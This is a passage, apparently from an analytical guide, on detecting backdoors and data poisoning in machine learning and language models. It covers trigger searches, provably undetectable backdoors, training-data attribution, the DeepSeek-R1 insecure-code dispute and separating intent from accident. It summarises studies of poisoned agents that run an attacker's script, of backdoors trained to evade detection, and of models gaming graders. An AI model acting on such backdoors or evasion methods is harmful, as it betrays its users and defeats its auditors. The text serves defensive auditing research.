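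The clustering step also assumes that malicious providers do not cooperate. Jia and colleagues simulated a customer with only three providers, who gives each the same job five times. The malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models. The method still identified that provider, because ten of the 15 models were honest. If eight of 16 providers colluded and returned identical models, the 28 distances between those models would all be zero. Those distances would form the tightest cluster in the list, so the test would treat the colluding providers as honest and flag the honest ones.

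## What can be learned when the trigger is unknown or no clean model can be trained?

Reference pools and replicated training both require training more models. Even one clean training run of a large language model may cost too much, and an auditor who downloads a finished model often has neither its training data nor its training procedure. She can still run the model on any input she likes, and she may be able to compare it with another model that roughly resembles a clean version.

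### Why ordinary tests can show no difference

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers trained language models on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, 0.1 percent of which was poisoned. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as forum answers and notes on software changes. In them, file paths containing the word "anthropic" called for a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. After this first stage, called pretraining, the researchers trained the models on clean data to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

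The finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7 percent of triggered prompts and 0.0 percent of ordinary ones. Tests of ability did not reveal the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5 percent on five general benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for the clean model. At the end of training, they scored slightly better than the clean model on one measure of command writing (67.2 against 64.6 percent) and slightly worse on another (11.5 against 11.9 percent). With only one clean run for comparison, gaps this small could easily be training variation.

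Testing more ordinary prompts may not help, because the trigger may never turn up. If one prompt in a million contains it, a test of 100,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

An attacker can also train a model to look normal. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) penalised models during training for departing from a clean copy on ordinary inputs. In three of the four base models, a backdoor that makes answers strongly negative still worked on an average of about 68 percent of triggered prompts, but only 3 percent of prompts without the trigger. However, the penalty removed much of the fourth model's general ability, and it cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from 39 percent to 9 percent.

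Guessing the trigger quickly becomes impractical. If the trigger is a shape in the last four readings at one substation, and each reading can take 20 distinguishable levels, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, possible shapes. Across the 300 substations, that makes 48 million possible triggers. If the trigger needs a shape at two substations at once, there are more than a thousand trillion. But a model may also react to inputs that resemble the trigger, which makes the search easier. For example, the agent's backdoor worked equally well on file paths that never appeared in the poison.

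### One answer or thirty-two

The figure of 92.7 percent depends on how the researchers counted. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so they sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of producing the command in a single answer, then

**share of prompts with a success = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²**

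If every prompt had an 8 percent chance of producing the command in each answer, that would be enough to reach 93 percent by the any-of-32 rule, which counts a prompt if at least one of its 32 answers contains the command (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The measured rate per answer was 50.9 percent, so the prompts must differ greatly. For example, if half the prompts produced the command every time and the other half 6 percent of the time, the rate would be 53 percent per answer and 93 percent by the any-of-32 rule. Neither figure can be calculated from the other without knowing how the rate varies between prompts.

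| Parameters | Success in any of 32 answers (range over three seeds) | Success per answer (range over three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |

Clean and suspect models therefore need the same sampling rule, including the same number of answers per prompt and the same degree of randomness. Comparing the smallest poisoned model with itself, using one answer per prompt on one side and 32 on the other, would produce a gap of 12 percentage points solely because the number of answers differed.

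The choice of rule also affects the measured rate of rare events when the trigger is absent. The study tested a second trigger, a string of unusual punctuation marks. On the same tasks without the string, poisoned models gave the command in at most 0.06 percent of answers, but on as many as 1.0 percent of prompts by the any-of-32 rule. The clean models never gave it under either rule, so the choice of rule doesn't undermine the study's comparison of poisoned and clean models.

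Some forecasting models produce random samples of possible futures. If the sampled forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, the highest of 32 will typically be about 1 megawatt above the average. If the suspect model's highest sample were compared with a single sample from a clean model, the difference would look like a planted increase.

### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recover a trigger from the model alone. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. For the test, they built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, and writing negatively, either in general or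 about one person.

Gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. The standard version starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients computed from the model to choose swaps that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards even though nobody planted them.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The result shows how often an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it in the right place, which is easier than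 finding it. Testing single tokens already takes about 3.6 million answers, and pairing the same tokens would give 576 million two-token phrases.

An auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger phrase to find a backdoor. One model trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97 percent. The auditor could therefore discover such a backdoor and still be wrong about which phrase the attacker intended.

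High scores can also be false alarms. In one backdoored model, half of the candidates that were not triggers still produced the harmful behaviour at least 53 percent of the time. In another, 97 percent of random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe, so ranking first did little to distinguish the trigger. In other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

These false alarms all come from poisoned models. For clean models, Hughes and colleagues report no outlier comparable to a planted trigger, but they give no false-alarm rate. Their main comparison includes only six clean models, one for each base model, so even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 39 percent.

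They reduced the number of false candidates by also measuring, inside the model, how strongly a change in the input alters the link between the weights and a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers usually lowered this measure sharply, while most jailbreaks did not. Keeping only candidates that lowered it to 80 percent or less of its normal value removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 70 percent instead, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

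The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but the auditor in their scenario has no matched clean model to measure them against.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. For example, a company that trains a model to assess loan applications for a bank could keep a secret key. With that key, the company could later change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

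One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds the check into the model, which then gives the attacker's chosen output for any input with a valid signature. An auditor who can only submit inputs would in effect have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the added check.

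A second construction is undetectable even if the auditor sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed recipe on the agreed data and rigs only the random numbers. This hides the backdoor in the same random choices that cause training variation, so even a large reference pool would not expose it. The proof covers simple networks built on random features, and it assumes certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the customer could supply the random numbers herself, but she would also need proof that the company had used them.

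*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer and keeps a secret pattern that, when added to any input, barely changes the output. In a forecasting model of this type, the attacker could use the pattern to alter recent readings while leaving the forecast almost unchanged.

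Even unlimited computing power would not make this backdoor easy to detect, because rigged and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is ε, every possible test obeys

**chance of flagging a rigged model ≤ chance of flagging an honest model + ε**

If the distance ε between the distributions of honest and rigged models is 0.02, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest models can catch at most 7 percent of rigged ones. This distance shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly. The theorem also requires the first layer to stay fixed during training, the later layers to neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range.

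*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers, but its proof compares the altered model with a noisy copy of the original instead of a model from a new clean training run.

### Why effective data poisoning may leave a trace

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that effective poisoning of a dataset is always detectable. Their test compares a suspect dataset with an earlier, clean version. For a given image, it calculates a p-value for each possible label, which is the share of examples that fit the dataset no better than the image would with that label.

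One of their examples is a poison that makes a model label military jets as airliners when the picture contains a small magenta square. For a picture of a jet with the square, the p-values might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The test statistic is the largest number in the last column, 0.03. Since this is below 0.05, neither label is plausible under both datasets at the 5 percent level. With two independent clean datasets, this would happen for at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, of images. If it happens much more often, chance doesn't explain the difference between the datasets.

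The guarantee follows from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. The poison must make the attacker's label the only plausible one for triggered inputs, and that label must have been implausible before. The guarantee may not cover a weaker attack, but the test may still detect it. In their experiments, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded only 35 percent of the time, and the test missed 9 percent of the poison, with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent.

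The theorem requires a finite set of labels and explicitly excludes time series. The nearest equivalent for forecasts is SafeTime's requirement that the average distortion be nonzero. SafeTime still missed one working backdoor.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) resolves much of the apparent conflict by asking how the backdoor got into the model. If the attacker acts only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. An attacker who edits the weights or rigs the random numbers doesn't face this limit.

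Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On the hard rule, the attacker's and defender's models all scored between 48 and 51 percent, about the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

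This defender starts with examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels from the poisoned model by searching for strings that made it produce the attacker's exact phrase. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. This search probably worked better than those in ToxScreen because it targeted one fixed phrase that a clean model would hardly ever write, while many inputs can make a model answer a harmful request.

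The results differ in what the attacker controls and what the auditor has.

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the auditor has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Direct change to the model | Answers to inputs she submits | No practical test finds a difference |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Rigged random numbers | Weights and training data | No practical test works on certain simple networks |
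| Bogdanov and colleagues | Rigged random numbers in the first layer | Weights | No test works much better than chance on a class of deep networks |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Changed training data | Clean and suspect versions of the data | Effective poisoning of labelled data is detectable |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | Weights and enough labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

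Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. A network operator that suspects its own records were poisoned therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a trace in them, but one that buys a finished model from an untrusted company may have no test that works.

### Substitutes for a clean model

When a full clean run is too expensive, an auditor can compare the suspect with an earlier checkpoint, a smaller replica or another model from the same family. Each choice adds a term to the comparison:

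**suspect − substitute = effect of the poison + effect of the substitution + difference between the runs' deviations**

An earlier checkpoint from the same run shares the suspect's starting weights and much of its history, but it has had less training and may already contain the poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the three 4-billion-parameter models had seen all the poison by the end of pretraining. At that point, they gave the attacker's command on 1.3 to 85.0 percent of triggered prompts by the any-of-32 rule. After the next stage of training, on clean data, the range was 83.8 to 97.7 percent. Pretraining alone hadn't taught the models the conversation format used in the test, so the test could miss most of the backdoor's effect. An auditor who assumed the 1.3 percent model was nearly clean would have wrongly blamed the later clean data for the backdoor.

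Later training can also strengthen a backdoor that barely works. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) studied agents poisoned to consult an outside source that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 0 to 0.2 percent of the time. The agents then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Nobody had tampered with this stage, but it raised the success rate to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and between 13 and 30 percent on new ones. The source could give correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward. So checkpoints can show when a behaviour became common, but that may be long after somebody planted it.

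If the auditor knows when the suspect records entered training, she can restart from the last checkpoint before that point and continue on clean data. This takes less compute than a full run and gives a model with the same total amount of training. It doesn't work if the suspect records were shuffled throughout the run.

She can sometimes measure the effect of the substitution on other models. Suppose the suspect predicts 1.6 megawatts more than its own checkpoint from halfway through training. In ten clean models from similar electricity networks, the second half of training raised the forecast by 1.2 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The earlier formula for ten runs gives a plausible range of 0.0 to 2.4 megawatts for the change in another clean model, so the suspect's change is unremarkable. This assumes that the suspect's network is similar enough for its model to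 behave like the other ten.

Smaller replicas are most useful in pairs, with one trained on clean data and the other on the suspect data, because size then can't explain a difference between them. The full-sized model may still react differently to the same poison. In the agent study, average attack success by the any-of-32 rule was 13.1 percent for models with 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7 percent for those with 4 billion, and one of the small models reached only 0.5 percent. A backdoor in a small replica is therefore strong evidence against the data, but failing to find one is little evidence that the larger model is clean.

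Shrinking the dataset along with the model may also leave too little poison to plant a backdoor, since a random tenth of the records contains only about a tenth of the poison. In the agent study's single-seed tests, 250 poisoned documents produced no working backdoor at any of the three model sizes.

Models from the same family may differ in size, data and training recipe at once. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has a related model known to be clean. They also found that models in the same family can react differently to poisoning. The strongest backdoor for labelling harmful messages as safe worked 100 percent of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 15 percent in one with 8 billion and 96 percent in one with 70 billion.

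Comparing related models can also miss a backdoor that they share. If two companies fine-tune the same poisoned base model on clean data, both versions may respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them would show no difference even if the auditor happened to try the trigger.

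## When does a real difference show deliberate poisoning?

To conclude that somebody poisoned a model, an investigator must show that the difference exceeds training variation, that particular data caused it, and that someone placed that data on purpose. Each can be true without the next. For example, OpenAI's models did mention goblins more often, and the company traced this to a reward signal, but nobody had intended the habit.

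Suppose the network operator has retrained several models on the suspect records, and the models still forecast about 1.6 megawatts too much at the same substation. Training variation no longer explains the gap, but the operator doesn't yet know which records are responsible, or whether they reflect sabotage, a faulty meter or a new factory.

### Which records caused the difference?

The obvious experiment is to remove some records, retrain, and see whether the gap disappears. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a hypothesis test. The test is defined over many hypothetical training runs, half of which include a set of examples S. An observer sees one output from a run, such as a forecast, and has to decide whether S was in the data. The easier the decision, the more influence S has.

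The observer can make two kinds of error. The type I error rate, α, is the share of runs with S that she wrongly puts in the "without" group. The type II error rate, β, is the share of runs without S that she wrongly puts in the "with" group. The score μ combines them:

**μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)**

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, because 95 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. If α is 5 percent and β is 20 percent, μ is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. If S has no effect, β is 95 percent when α is 5 percent, and μ is zero. When the outputs are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the size of μ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If forecasts differ by 1.6 megawatts on average and the standard deviation is 0.5 megawatts, the size of μ is 3.2. The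 sign of μ shows the direction of the influence.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm uses signals from a single run. At regular checkpoints, it computes the weight change that would teach the model a chosen test answer and scores how similar this is to the change that a batch of training data would cause. It scores batches with S and batches without S, and treats the two sets of scores as if they came from separate runs.

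With this shortcut, the model trains on S throughout, so f-INE includes no run without it. The algorithm also reports the largest μ over all possible thresholds, which will rarely be exactly zero even for an irrelevant example. Its scores are therefore more useful for choosing which records to investigate than for proving that those records caused anything.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on a language model they had poisoned to give slanted opinions. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and added 50 examples with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the combined set. On ten multiple-choice questions per topic, the poisoned model gave 40 percent more negative answers about Biden and 60 percent more about abortion than a model fine-tuned on the clean set.

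On average over three runs, f-INE placed more than 60 percent of the Biden poison in the most influential fifth of the data. LESS, an earlier method that compares only the averages of the similarity scores, placed 44 percent there, and a random ranking would place 20 percent. One poisoned answer was a story about Biden's childhood with only a few negative remarks. It scored 0.04 with LESS and 2.64 with f-INE, because the average similarity scores with and without the story were close but the distributions had different tails.

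The top fifth holds about 200 examples, and only about 30 of them would be the Biden poison, so most of what an investigator would have to read is harmless. She also has to know which behaviour to look for, because f-INE measures influence on test questions that she chooses.

### Effects that disappear in the noise

Even full retraining often can't show whether a single example mattered. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They removed one training image at a time, retrained from ten different sets of starting weights, and tested whether the model's error on each test image had changed. The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When they kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the order of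 the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Some training images reliably affected the model's error on particular test images, but such pairs were rare.

They also compared several quick estimates of influence with the results of retraining. In the comparison on digits, none of the estimates correlated with the true average effects, probably because they describe one small step away from a finished model, while retraining without an example can change the whole training run. f-INE also relies on this kind of estimate, so the same doubt applies to it, although finding 50 related examples is easier than measuring the effect of one.

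Retraining is also how researchers check whether an attribution method works. They train models on many random subsets of the data and calculate the correlation between the outputs the method predicted and the outputs the models gave. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how training variation distorts this check. They treat each output as the expected output for that subset plus noise from the particular run. The noise lowers the correlation:

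**measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)**

R is the number of retrainings per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between the subsets' expected outputs. The table shows their typical values of λ and the formula's score for a perfect method.

| Task | λ | Perfect method, 1 retraining per subset | Perfect method, 5 retrainings per subset |
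|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Matching questions with answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A method that scores 0.48 on the photographs could therefore be perfect or mediocre. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the method works on a suspected set of poisoned records, because the check uses random subsets and poisoned records are far from random.

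The operator therefore needs several training runs with the suspected records and several without them. She should also remove random sets of the same size, because if the gap shrinks whichever records she removes, the shrinkage is not evidence against the suspected ones.

### Auditing the labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Dey and Islam (2026) study one such attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10 in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. FLIP changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels. The resulting model classifies 99.7 percent of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covers the image.

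A simple audit counts how many of each picture's nearest neighbours have a different label. Which pictures count as neighbours depends on the network that describes them. Dey and Islam tested the audit on an attack that labels dogs as cats. When they used the poisoned model's internal descriptions, the AUC was 0.546, hardly better than guessing, because the model had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. The AUC was 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen these labels, and 0.995 with a model trained on the correct labels, so training on labels does not in itself make the audit fail.

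Dey and Islam also deleted the 2,728 pictures that each audit ranked as most suspicious and trained a new model on the rest. The table shows three audits for the attack on dogs, all using DINOv2. Confident Learning is a published method that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find wrong labels.

| Audit | AUC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
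| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Similarity to each class's average picture | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest AUC of the three produced the safest model. AUC measures how well an audit ranks all 50,000 pictures, but only the highest-ranked are deleted. Without any audit, the attack succeeded 94.7 percent of the time. A model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1 percent of dogs with the trigger for cats. Even the best result in the table is above that rate, so part of the backdoor remains. The audit with the lowest AUC is also the easiest to evade. Against an attacker who knew about it, it found 1.4 percent of the changed labels, while the nearest-neighbour audit found 58.5 percent.

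Retraining the model gives an investigator better evidence than the scores do. A high score means that a picture's label looks wrong. If the backdoor disappears when she retrains without the high-scoring pictures, but remains when she retrains without the same number of randomly chosen pictures, then some of the high-scoring pictures caused it.

### Poison that needs clean data

Testing suspicious records on their own can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael,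 and never if it mentioned another name. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took still produced no German answers.

The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled higher digits, the network classified 9.8 percent of other digits with the patch as 7. When 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 were added to the training data, this rose to 60.5 percent.

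The paper explains this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either, and it mostly attaches it to the task. Clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

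**L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))**

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is zero and L stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did bring the rate of German answers back to zero.

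Removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean ones makes the backdoor disappear, so a removal test would identify both as causes. If the two sets came from different suppliers, the test alone could not show which supplier had tampered with the data. The investigator should therefore test suspected records in the mixture where they occurred, and should not rule out a batch just because it has no effect by itself. The experiments cover two small language models and one digit classifier, so it isn't known how common the effect is in large training runs.

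### Innocent causes that look planted

After finding the responsible records, the operator still needs to know how they got there. Besides the tennis ball in ImageNet, which occurs naturally but looks planted, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* also describes a planted trigger that looks natural. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. Every label was correct, and someone could have produced a similar dataset in good faith by photographing cats in hats. In CIFAR-10, deer antlers have this effect without any tampering.

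Telling planted triggers from natural ones takes some assumption about the attack, and the paper's own is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. It defines strength as the effect of one more example:

**strength at *k* examples = g(*k* + 1) − g(*k*)**

Here g(*k*) is the average output, on inputs with the feature, of models that saw exactly *k* training examples with it. The assumption helps a defender choose what to delete, but it can't establish intent, because innocent features can be strong too. In an example from the paper, each extra picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed.

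Mislabelled data raises the same problem, but the pattern of errors can help. In Dey and Islam's attack on dogs, at least 1,415 pictures of dogs were labelled "cat". Careless annotators could make that mistake, since even models trained on correct labels confuse the two animals. In the attack on trucks, at least 1,006 trucks were labelled "deer", and clean models almost never confuse those. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the truck labels, but a software fault that mixed up class numbers in one batch of files might.

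A change of data source can also create a trigger. For example, the operator might buy meters from a new manufacturer, which repeat their last reading whenever the connection fails. Connections fail mostly in storms, when people stay at home and use more electricity. A model trained on these records could learn to predict a rise in demand after four identical readings. An auditor would find an odd input pattern that occurs only at certain substations and reliably raises the forecast.

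Developers can even create a backdoor unintentionally while trying to make a model safer. In inoculation prompting, they train a model on examples of bad behaviour paired with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way without the instruction. *Homeopathic Learning* tested this with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, mixed with ordinary answers to similar tasks. Under the special instruction, 15.7 percent of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 4.3 percent before training. Under a normal instruction, the rate was 4.5 percent, so the special instruction had become a trigger for misaligned answers.

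### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave it 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, and repeated each prompt five times. The customer's identity was irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt described no customer, and 27.2 percent did when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

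Each description's result is based on 250 answers. If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the p-value for Tibet alone is about 0.03. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four p-values that low. However, CrowdStrike also found significant increases for the Uyghurs and for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance differences should be no more likely for politically sensitive terms than for others. The post gives no p-values, so the strength of this pattern is hard to judge.

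CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller version of the model. That version was trained on the full-sized model's answers, so it isn't an independent training run. We don't know whether a second run of DeepSeek's training process would produce the same weakness.

Other attempts to measure the effect have not settled the matter. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several experiments that failed to reproduce the result. In one of them, the grader judged 85 percent of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive term, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the people repeating the study had no security background.

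In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used automatic code scanners on different tasks and found flaws in only 1.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1's programs. Estimates of how often the model writes vulnerable code range from 1.8 to 85 percent, depending on the tasks and the grader, which is a much wider spread than the disputed effect of 8 percentage points.

*SecDrift* also shows why a placebo is useful in such a study. Across six models, the scanners flagged 14.0 percent of programs for neutral prompts and 11.4 percent for prompts that mentioned critical industries such as nuclear power. This is weak evidence that models write safer code for critical industries, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.24), it vanished without two of the nine types of flaw, and the placebo prompts, which were about online shopping and online teaching, gave 10.5 percent. CrowdStrike's list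 includes neutral customers, such as companies based in the USA, but its post gives no separate rates for them.

CrowdStrike writes that it lacks the information to assess the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have attached negative associations to certain names, which affected the code. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports two other possibilities: rules that tell the model to give some groups weaker answers, and a shortage of good code from regions such as Tibet. The OECD's incident database entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) calls the exact intent speculative.

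The evidence of deliberate training is much stronger for the model's refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a full plan for the code and a remark that the group was sensitive, but its answer was a one-line refusal. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives DeepSeek an obvious reason to train the model to refuse such requests. None of this shows that anyone wanted the code to be insecure when the model did write it.

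Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested newer models with prompts from a supposed US government agency. One of four Chinese models wrote code with 130 percent more vulnerabilities than without the prompt, two others wrote 20 and 5 percent more, and the fourth showed no change. Such uneven results from companies under the same laws don't point clearly to a common policy of sabotage. According to the report, the models "did not generate backdoors" in the code. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 tests could be scored, and the requests a model accepts may differ from those it refuses.

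### How often is a flagged model poisoned?

In the mystery-shopping example, most of the flagged providers were honest because few providers cheated. The same applies to models. Suppose that 1 percent of models are poisoned, and that a test detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and 495 of the 9,900 others:

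**chance that a flagged model is poisoned = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%**

If 10 percent of all models were poisoned, two-thirds of the models flagged by the same test would be poisoned, compared with less than 2 percent if only 0.1 percent of all models were.

Even 15 percent may be too high, because the false-alarm rate is usually measured on clean models trained with the same data and recipe. A test that detects a planted change in the data will often detect a harmless one too. In the next example, 10 percent of the models have harmless changes in their data, and the test flags 90 percent of those as well.

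| Type of model | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent change in the data | 1,000 | 900 |
| No change | 8,900 | 445 |

Now only 90 of the 1,435 flagged models are poisoned, or about 6 percent. More clean runs could reduce the 445 false alarms caused by training variation, but not the 900 caused by real differences.

### What counts as evidence of intent?

An investigator can combine the test with other evidence using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if somebody poisoned the model than if nobody did. In the first calculation, the flag has a ratio of 90/5, or 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. Raising the probability to 95 percent then requires other evidence with a combined ratio of about 100, and repeating the same test on the same model adds little to that ratio.

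A specific trigger is only moderate evidence of poisoning, because ordinary training can also produce specific triggers, such as antlers or faulty meters. The evidence is stronger when the trigger has no natural connection with the output, and stronger still when only one party benefits from the output. The agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* downloaded a script from the attacker's address, which a model would hardly ever learn to do from innocent data. A forecast that rises after four odd readings has many more possible explanations.

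A dose response, in which the behaviour grows stronger with more of the suspected records, is good evidence that those records cause it, as in the sweep from 15 to 24 poisoned examples described earlier. A dose response is weak evidence of intent, because natural features also grow stronger with more examples. Its absence doesn't rule out the records as the cause. When *Homeopathic Learning* kept the training set at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists poisoned and fell to zero with all of them poisoned.

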